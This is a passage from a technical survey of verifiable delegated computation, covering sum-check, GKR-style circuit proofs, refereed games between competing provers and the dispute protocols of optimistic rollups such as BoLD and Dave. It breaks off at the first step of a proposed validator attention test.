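The liar has two chances to escape, each with probability at most 1/101, so its lie survives with probability at most 2/101, or just under 2 percent. In general, two different polynomials of degree D in one variable agree in at most D points. For a polynomial with v variables, each of degree at most D, and arithmetic modulo a prime p, the bound is therefore

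vD/p.

The verifier can make this probability arbitrarily small by choosing a larger prime. With 100 variables of degree 2 and a prime near 2⁶⁴, a false sum passes the check with probability about 1 in 10¹⁷. The bound comes from counting points, so the soundness is statistical.

The prover must send each polynomial before it learns the challenge that will test it. A lying prover that knew the first challenge would be 10 could send 90X + 60. Modulo 101, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 60 and 49, which add up to 8, and its value at 10 is 51, which is correct. The prover could then finish the protocol honestly. This is why sum-check needs one round for each variable. Walfish and Blumberg compare the prover to a witness under cross-examination, where each answer limits the answers the witness can still give, until a lying witness has none left.

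### IP = PSPACE

Sum-check also applies to logic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then x AND y is the product xy, NOT x is 1 − x, and x OR y is x + y − xy. These rules, known as *arithmetization*, turn a logical formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for every assignment that makes the formula true and 0 for every other. Summing the polynomial over all assignments counts the ones that make the formula true. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute this number for every formula, but an all-powerful prover can convince a weak verifier of it with one round per variable. Gutoski and Watrous (2004), in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, credit arithmetization to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan.

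To decide who wins a game, the verifier needs formulas of the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move …". If a and b are the results for the two values of a variable, "for every" becomes the product ab, and "there is" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Each product would double the degree, so the full protocol adds steps that bring it back down. These formulas can express every problem in PSPACE, so one prover is enough for all of them.

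One prover also cannot do more. A machine with a polynomial amount of memory can work through all possible conversations between the verifier and a prover, one at a time, and calculate the best prover's chance of success. *IP* is the class of problems for which a single prover can convince a verifier that tosses coins and runs in polynomial time. The two arguments together give

IP = PSPACE.

The theorem did not help anyone who wanted to delegate a computation. According to Walfish and Blumberg, the early protocols required exponential time from the prover and did not appear to save the verifier any work.

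### From one circuit layer to the next

In *Delegating Computation* (2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum give a protocol in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time. They call such a prover a "muggle", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

The protocol works on a circuit arranged in layers. Layer 0 contains the output gate, layer d contains the input, and each gate takes two values from the layer below it. The lecture notes *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* begin with a naive way to check such a circuit. The prover states the output, then the values of the two gates that feed the output gate, then the values of the four gates that feed those, and so on. If the output is false, the prover must also lie about at least one value in each layer below. The verifier cannot tell which value is false,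 but an honest opponent would point to it. The number of claims doubles with every layer, and if the verifier follows only one claim at random, it may pick a true one at any layer and miss the lie.

Goldwasser and colleagues replace this opponent with algebra. They treat a whole layer as one polynomial, the *low-degree extension* of its values. Suppose an arithmetic circuit uses numbers modulo 101, and one of its layers has four gates, labeled (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), with the values 0, 1, 2 and 4 in that order. The only polynomial that has these values at these points and raises no variable above the first power is g(x, y) = xy + 2x + y.

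The extension also has values at points such as (10,7), where there is no gate. If the prover changes the last gate's value from 4 to 5, the extension becomes 2xy + 2x + y. The two polynomials differ by xy, which is zero only when x or y is zero. One false gate value therefore makes the polynomial wrong at 10,000 of the 10,201 points.

Write V_i for the extension of layer i. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, write out the formula that connects each layer to the next:

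V_i(z) = Σ B_i(z, u, w) · V_{i+1}(u) · V_{i+1}(w).

The sum runs over all pairs of gates u and w in the layer below. The factor B_i describes how the gates are wired and what each one does, and does not depend on the input. An AND gate fits the formula directly because its value is the product of two values. An OR gate also needs terms with a single value x, so Kol and Raz add a gate with constant value 1 to every layer and write x as x · 1.

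The protocol uses this formula to work down from the output to the input:

1. The prover claims an output, which is the value of V₀ at one point.
2. The two sides run sum-check on the formula for that value. At the end, the verifier has two random points, u and w, and needs the values of V₁ there. It calculates the wiring factor itself and asks the prover for V₁(u) and V₁(w).
3. The verifier draws a line through u and w and asks for V₁ along that line, as a polynomial in one variable. It checks that this polynomial gives the two claimed values at u and w, then picks a random point on the line.
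4. The prover now has one claim left to defend, about V₁ at that point. The two sides repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer below.
5. The last claim concerns the extension of the input at one point. The verifier calculates this value from the input and accepts the output if the two agree.

Step 3 prevents the number of claims from doubling. Suppose V₁ is the polynomial g, u is (3,5) and w is (10,7), so the true values are 26 and 97. The points on the line are (3 + 7t, 5 + 2t), and along it g equals 14t² + 57t + 26, which is 26 at t = 0 and 97 at t = 1. If the verifier picks t = 2, the remaining claim is that g(17,9) = 95. If either value had been false, the prover would have had to send a different quadratic, which would agree with the true one for at most two of the 101 values of t.

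A false output therefore forces the prover to make a false claim about each layer in turn, down to the input, unless it gets lucky with a challenge. The verifier can check the claim about the input without the prover's help.

### Which circuits it covers, and at what cost

In Kol and Raz's summary, the protocol takes d · polylog(s) rounds and d · polylog(s) bits of communication, where s is the size of the circuit, d is its depth (the number of layers), and polylog(s) is a fixed power of the logarithm of s. The honest prover's work is polynomial in s. In Jin's (2024) statement of the theorem, an honest prover always succeeds, and the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/100. Six independent runs would reduce this to one in a trillion. The protocol is *public-coin*, so the verifier can send its random challenges openly.

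The verifier's work is d · polylog(s), plus the time to read the input and evaluate its extension. This holds only if the circuit is *log-space uniform*, meaning that a program whose memory grows with the logarithm of s can compute the wiring. For an irregular circuit, computing the wiring factor could take as much work as reading the whole circuit. The prover and verifier also need a formula for every gate, so the method fails for a computation that consults an oracle, such as human judgement.

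Kol and Raz point out that log-space uniform circuits of polynomial size can decide every problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The protocol therefore applies widely, but how much work it saves the verifier depends on the circuit's depth, or number of layers. A circuit can add a billion numbers in pairs with about 30 layers, which saves the verifier a great deal of work. The verifier saves no work if the circuit needs a layer for every step of the program, as it may when each step depends on the result of the previous one.

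A better single-prover protocol could not remove this limit entirely. The argument that IP cannot go beyond PSPACE also works on a smaller scale. If a proof needs only a short conversation with a fast verifier, a machine with little memory can decide the same question by going through every possible conversation. Statistical soundness with one prover and a very fast verifier is therefore possible only for problems that need little memory. Bisection with hashes avoids this restriction because it provides only computational soundness and relies on an honest opponent.

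Early implementations added further restrictions. Walfish and Blumberg describe CMT, a system that improved the protocol and cut the prover's work by orders of magnitude. It was fast, partly because it needed no cryptography, but it handled only circuits made of similar blocks side by side and could not check which of two numbers was smaller. It suited clients that could not store their own data, because the verifier processed each item of input as it arrived and then discarded it.

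### Two provers and one round

Sum-check takes many rounds because the verifier must keep each challenge secret until the prover has answered. With two provers, the verifier can ask all its questions at once, because it can give a challenge to one prover and hide it from the other.

Suppose now that provers A and B claim different totals for the sum of g. The verifier asks A for g(X,0) + g(X,1). At the same time, it sends the number 10 to B and asks for g(10,Y). It keeps a second random number, 7, to itself. The honest answers are 5X + 1 from A and 11Y + 20 from B.

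The verifier checks B's answer first. It calculates g(10,7) = 97 and compares this with the value of B's line at 7. B did not know the number 7, so a false line passes with probability at most 1/101. If B fails, B is the liar, and the verifier accepts A's total. If B passes, the verifier trusts B's line and uses it to calculate g(10,0) + g(10,1) = 51. It then compares 51 with the value of A's line at 10, a number A did not know. If A claimed 8 and sent 6X + 1, its line gives 61, so A loses.

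Since at least one prover is honest, the verifier makes a mistake only if the other lies and passes its test, which happens with probability at most 1/101. A failed test identifies the liar, so the verifier always reaches an answer.

A third variable makes this harder. The verifier would have to ask A another question, which would contain the number 10. A receives all its questions together, so it could use that number to prepare a false answer to the first one. To prevent this, the verifier hides each point on a curve. In Kol and Raz's construction, A gets a curve, and B gets a line that meets the curve at a point A cannot identify. Each prover sends back a low-degree polynomial that gives the values along its curve or line. The verifier compares the two polynomials' values at the point where the curve and the line meet.

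A's next curve depends on another point of B's line, and B cannot tell which point. The curve passes through all the points that the verifier gets by adding one more coordinate to that point. A can work out the point but not the line, because the verifier chose the line's direction at random. A therefore learns nothing about where the line met the first curve.

The verifier prepares all the curves and lines in advance, sends one message to each prover, and gets one reply from each. It then works from the input back to the output. It first tests A's polynomial for the input layer against the value of the input's extension at one secret point, which it calculates itself. Each polynomial that passes gives the verifier a value for testing a polynomial from the other prover. The prover who sent the first polynomial to fail is the liar.

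The one-round, statistically sound protocol of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, which they developed independently, also gives the provers different curves through a secret point. Kol and Raz's one-round version exchanges d · polylog(s) bits, and they show how to reduce this with more rounds. For any number of rounds r up to log d, the communication is

d^(1/r) · polylog(s).

For a circuit with a million layers, the first factor is 1,000,000 with one round, 1,000 with two and 100 with three. The same kind of trade-off arises when the provers split a disputed trace into more than two pieces. To finish in r rounds, they have to split a trace of T steps into about T^(1/r) pieces each time.

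The basic error in Kol and Raz's protocol is large, at 1/log s, or 2.5 percent for a circuit of size 2⁴⁰. They cite a method by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum that reduces such errors by running many copies of a protocol in parallel.

Kol and Raz assume that the verifier has a private channel to each prover and that the provers do not communicate. This condition is easier to meet when one of the two provers is honest, because the honest prover will not pass on its questions and the verifier only has to stop the dishonest one from intercepting them. A program on a public blockchain cannot keep its questions private, so it cannot act as the verifier in this protocol, although it can in hash-based bisection.

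### What refereed games can decide

Complexity theorists call a contest between two all-powerful provers before a weak verifier a *refereed game*. Gutoski and Watrous attribute most of what is known about the power of these games to Feige and Kilian, whose results, for provers that cannot see each other's messages, depend on the number of rounds:

| Setting | Problems the verifier can decide |
|---|---|
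| One prover, polynomially many rounds | PSPACE |
| Two competing provers, one round | PSPACE |
| Two competing provers, polynomially many rounds | EXP |

EXP, the class of exponential-time problems, includes all of PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is larger. Koller and Megiddo showed that refereed games with polynomially many rounds can decide only problems in EXP.

Bisection gives some intuition for why the extra rounds help, because a computation of 2ⁿ steps needs only n halvings. Keeping the messages private also matters, because the 1988 PSPACE limit applies when the adversary sees the honest prover's messages first.

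Less was known about games with a fixed number of turns, where a turn is one question to one prover and its answer. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) shows that games with two turns decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, and leaves open the case of every fixed number from three upwards. According to *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015), refereed games can decide an even larger class, EXP^NP, if the provers may forget parts of the earlier conversation. This class contains the problems solvable in exponential time with a subroutine for NP problems, which are those whose solutions are easy to check.

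Isolated provers, even if none of them is honest, can let the verifier check harder problems than an ordinary refereed game can. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* states that two isolated provers, neither of which has to be honest, and one round are enough for NEXP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. For practical delegation, Blumberg and colleagues extended the Goldwasser-Kalai-Rothblum protocol to two isolated provers and built a system called Clover. Clover handled problems that earlier interactive proofs could not handle efficiently, although the implementation still had setup overhead.

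Classes such as PSPACE and EXP are too large for real provers, but the results also hold on a smaller scale. Kol and Raz report that Aaronson and Wigderson adapted Feige and Kilian's protocols to a setting in which two players each hold half of the input and question two competing provers. With polylogarithmic communication, the players can settle every problem in P in polylogarithmically many rounds. In one round, they can settle every problem solvable with logarithmic memory.

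Splitting the input between the players requires little extra communication. The low-degree extension is a sum of contributions from the individual inputs, so each player adds up the contributions from its own inputs, and one sends a single number to the other. Kol and Raz also use this setting to suggest a way to approach a hard problem in complexity theory, proving that no shallow circuit of polynomial size can compute some function. It would be enough to show that every one-round protocol for the function needs more than polylogarithmic communication.

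### Bisection, algebra or a succinct proof

A *SNARK* (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) replaces the conversation with one short message from the prover, which anyone can check later. *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025), a survey of fast provers, describes SNARKs in which the prover commits to a *witness* and then proves that the committed data is valid. For a delegated computation, the witness can be a record of the program's execution.

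Many SNARKs begin with an interactive protocol such as sum-check and have the prover compute the challenges itself by hashing all the messages so far. In the example with g, the prover would hash its claim and the line 5X + 1 to get the first challenge. A dishonest prover can try different false lines until the hash gives a convenient challenge. With a chance of 2/101 per attempt, it would need about 50 attempts. SNARKs therefore offer only computational soundness, and they need error probabilities so small that no feasible number of attempts is likely to succeed.

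| | Bisection | Layer-by-layer proof | One-round refereed protocol | SNARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provers | two or more, one honest | one | two, one honest | one |
| Rounds | about log T in a dispute | d · polylog(s) | one | one message from the prover |
| Further assumptions | collision-resistant hash, timely replies | none | private questions | secure commitments and hash function |
| Honest prover's work | fewer than 2T steps, plus hashing its states | polynomial in s | polynomial in s | running the program, plus a proof that covers every step |
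| Suitable computations | any deterministic program | shallow, regular circuits | shallow, regular circuits | general programs, in some systems |

According to Thaler, a SNARK prover's work consists mostly of committing to the data and proving that the committed data is well formed. He argues that the fastest SNARKs use sum-check to reduce both tasks by exploiting how often a program repeats the same few kinds of operation.

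Jolt is a system that proves that programs written for an ordinary processor ran correctly. Bagad et al. (2025) made one of its main sum-checks two to three times faster, and at least 20 times faster where the older methods were running out of memory. By March 2026, further improvements had made the part of the prover that contains this sum-check over ten times faster, and another important sum-check 1.7 to 2.2 times faster.

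For programs that run for about a billion processor cycles, sum-checks have taken 65 to 70 percent of the Jolt prover's time. Even if they took no time, the whole proof would be only about three times faster. All these figures compare one prover with another, but a client choosing between a SNARK and refereed delegation needs to know how much longer it takes to prove a computation than to run it.

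If generating a SNARK proof takes c times as much computation as running the program, the total is equivalent to 1 + c executions. Refereed delegation with n provers takes n executions as long as nobody lies. A SNARK therefore requires less computation than using two provers only if generating the proof takes less computation than running the program. Nehab and Teixeira computed electricity bills in 109 seconds. Proving that computation on the same processor core would take about 18 minutes if c were 10, and about three hours if c were 100. The difference matters most for programs that already require a lot of computation, such as large neural networks.

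A client with a SNARK can accept a result as soon as it has checked the proof, whereas a rollup that relies on disputes must allow days for challenges. The SNARK also protects the client when every available prover would profit from the same lie.

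## Disputes among many claimants

A verifier with n provers can remove the liars one dispute at a time, in at most n − 1 disputes. This works well for a client that has hired three servers. But anyone may take part on a public blockchain, and an adversary can mount a Sybil attack by registering as a thousand participants. A protocol for this setting must still guarantee the correct result if at least one participant is honest, without letting the number of liars determine how long the dispute lasts or how much work the honest party must do.

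The main application is the *optimistic rollup*. A blockchain such as Ethereum is a shared ledger whose computers all repeat the same calculations, which makes it slow and expensive. A rollup executes transactions elsewhere and posts only the resulting state on the ledger. Anyone who puts down a deposit, called a stake or bond, may post a claim about this state, and anyone may dispute the claim. A program on the ledger acts as the verifier. It accepts a claim that nobody disputes during a *challenge period* and otherwise runs a dispute protocol. Users withdrawing money from the rollup must wait until the claim is final, so a long dispute harms them even if the correct claim wins.

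### Clocks and the censorship budget

A player that does not reply in time loses, even if it is honest. An attacker with enough influence over which transactions enter the ledger can keep an honest player's moves out for a while, and the verifier cannot distinguish a censored player from one that refuses to move.

Protocol designers therefore assume a limit on censorship. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) gives the adversary a *censorship budget* C, the total time for which it can block honest moves, all at once or in pieces. For Ethereum, designers usually set C at about a week. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the major rollups chose challenge periods of roughly seven days to guard against an attacker that controls enough of Ethereum's stake to decide which blocks the chain accepts. Delphi Digital's *Dispute Resolution Comparison for Optimistic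 Rollups (ARDC Research Deliverable)* explains that a week also gives the community time to organise a recovery.

Each player's chess clock for a match starts with C + D, where C is the censorship budget and D is the time an honest player needs for all its moves without censorship, typically a few hours. Censorship can delay the honest player by at most C, so its clock never runs out. The liar can use up its own clock and censor the honest player for another week, so a match can last two challenge periods, or about two weeks. A match between two liars can last just as long.

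### One honest party against 1,024 liars

Canetti and colleagues proposed two ways to extend their protocol to many parties. The first eliminates the liars one by one. If one honest party faces 1,024 different false claims, this can take 1,024 matches. At two weeks per match, the dispute would last 2,048 weeks, or about 39 years.

Arbitrum, a rollup on Ethereum, had a related problem with the dispute protocol it deployed in 2020. Each participant could play only one match at a time, although different pairs could play simultaneously. Alvarez and colleagues describe an attack in which one participant posts a false claim and N − 1 accomplices post the true one. If the attacker controls the order of transactions, it can make the false claimant play all its accomplices before it meets an honest party. Each accomplice loses on purpose, as slowly as possible. With N stakes, the attacker causes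 a delay of about 2N challenge periods. Arbitrum therefore let only a fixed group of more than ten well-known parties take part.

The other way is for the honest party to play all 1,024 matches at once, which ends the dispute within two weeks. For a computation of a trillion steps, each match takes 40 rounds of bisection, so the honest party must send about 41,000 answers. If it handles the matches separately, it may also have to rerun almost the whole computation for each one. For the electricity bills that Nehab and Teixeira computed in 109 seconds, the reruns would take 31 hours on one processor core. For a computation that takes a day, they would occupy nearly 150 machines for a week. The liars can avoid this work by inventing their states.

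Adding honest parties does not reduce the number of matches each one must play. Ten honest parties would play 10,240 matches in total, because none can safely rely on another to defend the result they share.

### Losing on purpose

A knockout tournament among dishonest players could eliminate the correct result, because one of them can post it and then defend it badly. Otherwise the tournament would be convenient, since each match would eliminate one result and about half of the false ones would disappear in every round.

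In the earlier example of the eight-step machine, the correct result is 97. A saboteur claims 97 and meets an accomplice that claims 69. Both report the correct 93 at step 4. At step 6, the saboteur reports 84 and the accomplice reports the correct 85. They agree on 65 at step 5, so the verifier calculates the next state, gets 85, and rules against the saboteur. If the verifier then discards the result 97, it eliminates the honest party, which also claimed 97, from the tournament before that party has made a move.

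The verifier can discard just the saboteur and keep the result 97 for anyone else who claimed it. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a post by a contributor to the Cartesi rollup project, notes that bisection in this form identifies which party lied but not which result is false. Every honest party then has to post its own claim and defend it in its own matches.

Putting everyone who claims 97 into one team doesn't help either. The saboteur and the honest party would give different states for step 6, and the verifier would have to settle their disagreement before the team could answer. Nehab and Teixeira show that in the worst case, colluding team members force the honest party to prove every step of the computation, so the verifier saves no work compared with running the program itself.

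### Committing to the whole history

The saboteur succeeds because a claim about the final state does not specify the earlier states. Nehab and Teixeira therefore require each claim to include a *history commitment*, which they call a computation hash. It is the root of a Merkle tree whose leaves are the state roots after each step from 1 to T. Alvarez and colleagues developed the same idea independently.

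A match between two history commitments works as follows:

1. For each claim, one of its supporters sends the two hashes directly below the root. The verifier hashes them together and accepts them only if the result equals the root.
2. If the two claims have the same left hash, they agree on the first half of the history, and the verifier continues with the right hashes. Otherwise it continues with the left ones.
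3. The verifier repeats this until it reaches a single leaf, the first state on which the claims differ.
4. The supporters prove which state their claims contain just before that leaf. It is the same in both, so the verifier can check the step that follows it.

In the eight-step example, the honest history is 5, 26, 71, 93, 65, 85, 55, 97, and the liar's is 5, 26, 71, 93, 65, 84, 88, 69. The left hashes match because both cover 5, 26, 71 and 93. The right hashes differ, so the search moves to the right half. The commitments to (65, 85) and (65, 84) differ there, so the search continues into that pair and ends at step 6. The verifier calculates the step from 65 and rejects 84.

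A saboteur that has posted the correct commitment can no longer report 84 without finding a different pair of hashes with the same parent, which is a collision. It can only stay silent, and then anyone else can reply in its place, because the verifier accepts the correct hashes from any sender. The saboteur could also combine the correct result, 97, with a false history, but this would produce a different root, which the verifier would treat as a separate claim. Defeating that claim would not affect the honest one.

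Matches are now between claims instead of people. One honest party can post the correct claim, a second can make the next move, and a third can finish the match, even if they don't know or trust each other. Together they need only one stake on the original claim.

The drawback is that a party must compute a state root after every step, which takes far more work than executing a simple instruction. Nehab and Teixeira reduce this work with *sparse* commitments, which record a state only once in many steps. For the electricity bills, a commitment with one state every 2²⁴ steps contains about 611 states instead of 10 billion. Computing it increased the running time from 109 to 250 seconds on one core. If two sparse commitments differ, the parties make denser commitments to the disputed stretch, and repeat this until the commitments include every step.

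### Permissionless Refereed Tournaments

With history commitments, the verifier can safely run the knockout tournament. Nehab and Teixeira call their design *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*:

1. Participants post history commitments, and the verifier treats identical ones as a single claim.
2. It pairs the claims. All the matches in a round take place at the same time.
3. The winner of each match goes on to the next round, and the loser drops out.
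4. The last claim left is the result.

Each match eliminates one claim, so the verifier still has to referee 1,024 matches to eliminate 1,024 false claims. But it referees many of them at once, and most are between liars. The tournament reduces 1,025 claims to 513, then 257, 129, and so on, until one is left after 11 rounds. The honest side plays at most 11 matches, one at a time. With a million false claims, it would play at most 20.

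Nehab and Teixeira ran the electricity-bill program with one honest party and 300 dishonest ones. The honest party won after 9 rounds. The tournament took 128 minutes with all the processes on one computer, and they estimated it would take 72 minutes if each party had its own processor core. The referee was an ordinary server, so the test did not include censorship or the long time limits used on a blockchain.

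These clocks make the tournament slow. A claim that times out is gone for good, so every match has to allow for a full week of censorship, even if the adversary used up its budget in an earlier round. If each round takes two challenge periods, 11 rounds take 22 weeks. Alvarez and colleagues describe improved timing that reduces the total to

1 + ⌈log₂(1 + N)⌉ challenge periods

for N false claims, which is 12 weeks here. Even without censorship, the liars can still make the tournament last 11 weeks. Alvarez and colleagues designed a competing protocol, but *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, from the Cartesi side, also calls the tournament quite slow.

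Sparse commitments lengthen the delay. Two parties can support the same sparse claim but disagree about the steps between its recorded states, so each match can turn into a new tournament over a shorter stretch of the computation. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that, with L levels and N false claims in each tournament, an adversary can delay the result by ⌈log₂(1 + N)⌉ᴸ challenge periods without censorship. With one-week periods, the delay is 16 weeks for eight false claims and two levels, and 27 weeks for four false claims and three levels. They estimate that either attack would require fewer than 80 stakes.

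### BoLD

Alvarez and colleagues designed *BoLD* (Bounded Liquidity Delay) to replace Arbitrum's original protocol. All claims remain open at the same time instead of being disputed in separate matches, and each has a timer that runs only while the claim has no rival.

1. A party stakes a history commitment for the whole computation, and its timer starts.
2. If another party posts a different commitment, the two claims are rivals and both timers stop.
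3. Anyone can split a claim that has a rival by revealing the two hashes below its root. This creates one claim about each half of the stretch, with its own timer.
4. Two of these smaller claims are rivals if they cover the same stretch and agree on everything before it but not on the stretch itself. If they agree on the stretch as well, they become one shared claim.
5. When a claim about a single step has a rival, anyone can submit a proof of that step. If the proof is valid, the verifier sets the timer of the proven step to infinity.
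6. A claim's *total* is the time on its own timer plus the smaller total of its two halves. The first original claim to reach a fixed threshold wins.

The smaller total counts because a history is correct only if both halves are correct. In the eight-step dispute, the honest party and the liar share the claim about steps 1 to 4, so its timer runs. Their claims about steps 5 to 8 are rivals, and after two more splits, the dispute narrows to whether step 6 gives 85 or 84. The honest party proves that 65 leads to 85. Nobody can prove that it leads to 84, so that claim's timer stays stopped. The liar's claim about steps 7 and 8 has no rival, because it follows a different history, so its timer keeps running. This doesn't help the liar, because the smaller total counts at every level.

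A false claim gains time only while the liar is waiting for an honest reply. Delays and censorship can hold up the honest replies needed to defeat that claim by at most C + D in total, so the claim cannot gain more than C + D. For the same reason, the honest claim misses at most C + D of running time. If the threshold is slightly above C + D, the honest claim reaches it after about 2(C + D), and no false claim reaches it. Alvarez and colleagues prove these bounds for an adversary that cannot find hash collisions or forge a proof of a single step.

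The result does not depend on the number of false claims. Against 1,024 of them, BoLD takes at most about two weeks, or one week without censorship. But the honest side has to answer all the false claims in that time, and its number of moves can grow in proportion to their number. History commitments allow honest parties to share this work, whereas the earlier parallel protocol required each of them to play every match.

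Long computations are also a problem for BoLD, because a full history commitment for 2⁵⁵ steps would contain 36 quadrillion state roots. Alvarez and colleagues give a rough example with two levels. The first commitment records one state every 2²⁵ steps, which requires 2³⁰ state roots, about a billion. Once the dispute has narrowed to one stretch of 2²⁵ steps, the parties commit to every state within it, about 34 million more. Running the levels one after the other with separate clocks would multiply the delay, as in the tournament. BoLD instead combines the timers from all levels, so the delay is still limited to two challenge periods.

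The working version of BoLD has three levels, which Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* calls block, bigstep and smallstep. Parties must put down new stakes at each level, so the honest side may have to put down more stakes as the attack grows.

### Dave

Cartesi's researchers tried to make the tournament faster without requiring the honest party to fight everyone at once. Their design, which Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, present, does not eliminate a claim after one defeat. The verifier counts how often each claim has failed to win its group, and calls each failure a *demotion*. With the settings they recommend, the protocol works as follows:

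1. The verifier sorts the remaining claims by their number of demotions and divides them, in this order, into groups of four.
2. Every claim plays the other three in its group at the same time. Each side has nine hours on its clock: one for its moves and eight as a grace period in case of censorship. A round lasts 18 hours.
3. A claim that wins all its matches keeps its number of demotions. Every other claim in the group gets one more.
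4. The verifier eliminates a claim after 21 demotions.
5. It forms new groups and repeats the process until one claim is left.

An adversary has to censor the honest claim's supporters for at least eight hours each time it demotes the claim. Demoting it 21 times would take at least 168 hours, or one week. The designers therefore allow for one week of censorship over the entire dispute, not in every round. A liar can still stay silent on purpose, but its claim moves closer to elimination each time.

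The sorting in step 1 is essential because it groups claims with similar numbers of demotions, so the adversary cannot keep sacrificing the same claims to protect the others. If the adversary could choose the groups, it could pair its claims and make the same one in each pair lose every round. After 21 rounds, half its claims would be gone, but the other half would have no demotions, and the adversary could repeat the process with them. This would cause about as much delay as in the original tournament.

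Nehab and colleagues claim that disputes take two to five challenge periods. By their figures, a dispute with about a thousand claims takes 27 to 30 days without censorship and 42 to 45 days if the adversary uses its whole budget. They propose a version with ten-hour rounds, which would reduce these ranges to 15–17 and 23–25 days. In this version, a dispute with four billion claims and full censorship would take less than five weeks, but they have only conjectured that the same worst case applies to this version.

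The figures for the basic version also go beyond what they have proved. They used a computer to search through all the adversary's strategies for up to 4,096 claims, four group sizes and limits of 9 to 12 demotions. One simple strategy always caused the longest delay, so they used it to calculate the delay for other settings. Their proven bound on the number of rounds is

13K + log_G N + 2√(K log_G N),

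where K is the number of demotions that eliminates a claim, G the group size and N the number of claims. For K = 21, G = 4 and 1,025 claims, this gives 298 rounds, or more than seven months, whereas the calculated worst case is at most 40 rounds. The proof does establish that the delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of claims.

Dave avoids multiple levels by making each step cover many machine instructions. A party computes a state root only after each step. Once a match is down to one step, the verifier requires a succinct proof, similar to a SNARK, that the step is correct. The honest party has to prove only this small part of the computation in each match.

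### Replies to replies, and a tournament on Bitcoin

Optimism, another rollup on Ethereum, deals with saboteurs without history commitments. According to *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, anyone can answer any claim with a counterclaim, which anyone can counter in turn. A claim falls if any reply to it stands, and otherwise it stands. If a saboteur defends the correct result badly, an honest party adds a better reply to the same claim, and the bad one does no harm.

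Optimism runs all games at the same time, so disputes do not get longer as the number of claims grows. But the honest side has to answer every false claim and every damaging move, with a separate deposit for each reply. Delphi Digital gives the maximum depth as 73 moves. As in BoLD, later claims inherit the time already used, but Optimism extends the clock if too little time would be left for a reply. In 2024, Alvarez and colleagues knew of no security analysis of the released version.

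All these designs need a ledger that can run a program and use the outcome of one match to arrange the next. Bitcoin cannot do this, so *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) has the participants sign the transactions for every possible match in advance. The number of transactions grows with the square of the number of participants, but Lerner and Futoransky consider this practical for a thousand or more participants.

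The claimants first play a knockout tournament. The winner then faces the challengers in rounds that can double in size, from one challenger to two, then four. The deposits it wins in one round pay for its deposits in the next, so an honest claimant needs only a fixed amount of money to start. At this pace, it would face 1,024 challengers in 11 rounds. Each move has its own deadline instead of being timed by a chess clock, and Lerner and Futoransky assume that the deadline is long enough to make censorship cost more than the attacker could gain. An attacker willing to pay that price anyway can make an honest party miss its deadline and lose.

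### The designs compared

The table shows what the honest side has to do against N false claims. The delays are for N = 1,024 and one-week challenge periods. Where there are two figures, the lower is without censorship and the higher is with the full budget.

| Design | Honest effort | Delay | Claims the honest side stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One match at a time | up to N matches in a row | up to 39 years | one per honest party |
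| All matches at once | N matches at once for each honest party | 1 to 2 weeks | one per honest party |
| Tournament, one level | up to ⌈log₂(1 + N)⌉ matches, one at a time | 11 to 12 weeks | one |
| BoLD, one level | moves in proportion to N, all within the same period | 1 to 2 weeks | one |
| BoLD, several levels | as above, at each level | 1 to 2 weeks | one, plus further stakes at lower levels |
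| Dave, groups of four | up to three matches at a time, in a number of rounds that grows with log N | about 4 to 6½ weeks | one |
| Optimism | replies to all false claims and damaging moves at once | does not grow with N | one deposit per move |

The differences are much smaller when few people lie. With one false claim and no censorship, the tournament and BoLD each take one week, and Dave takes 21 rounds, or almost 16 days. Nehab and colleagues suggest running Dave and the older tournament in parallel and accepting whichever result comes first.

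## Whether an honest challenger turns up and can afford to stay

The dispute protocols assume that there is an honest participant. On a rollup, this participant has to rerun every transaction, notice a false claim, pay for its own moves and keep replying for a week or more. Most of this costs money even if nobody ever lies. The rewards also favor the attacker. As *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* points out, a winning defender gets none of the user deposits that a winning attacker can take.

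### The verifier's dilemma

A *validator* reruns a rollup's transactions and compares the result with the claim posted by the *proposer*. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) assumes that this costs a validator $600 a month and that the proposer posts a claim every ten minutes. At 4,320 claims a month, each check costs about 14 cents. Suppose a validator earns $1,000 for exposing a false claim. Checking then pays only if more than one claim in 7,200 is false, or about one every 50 days. If ten validators split the reward, they need a false claim about every five days to cover their costs.

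If every validator checks, no fraud succeeds, so a sensible proposer never attempts it. Each validator then loses $600 a month and has a reason to stop checking, especially if it expects the others to continue. Once they have all stopped, fraud becomes profitable, a problem known as the *verifier's dilemma*.

The proposer and validator can reach an equilibrium in which some frauds still succeed. Suppose there is one validator, a successful fraud brings in $1 billion, and a failed one costs the proposer a $10 million deposit. Fraud is worth trying unless the validator checks at least 99 percent of claims. In equilibrium, the validator skips about one check in a hundred, the proposer cheats about every 50 days, and a fraud succeeds about once in 14 years. Raising only the deposit makes fraud succeed more often. With $100 million at risk, less checking is enough to deter the proposer, so the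 validator can skip one check in 11, and a fraud succeeds every year and a half.

Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, find a similar weakness in TrueBit, an early system for buying computation through Ethereum. They find that in equilibrium, participants will with a small probability skip the work and report a random answer.

The dilemma is weaker for a business that runs a node for other reasons, because checking adds little to its costs. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ*, every node of its main rollup, Arbitrum One, checks claims by default and raises an alarm if one is false. Checking requires no deposit. But the alarm doesn't affect the ledger, so someone with money still has to dispute the claim.

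### Attention tests

Lee proposes to test validators at random and fine the ones that are not paying attention. The test works as follows:

1. The proposer posts a state root as usual.
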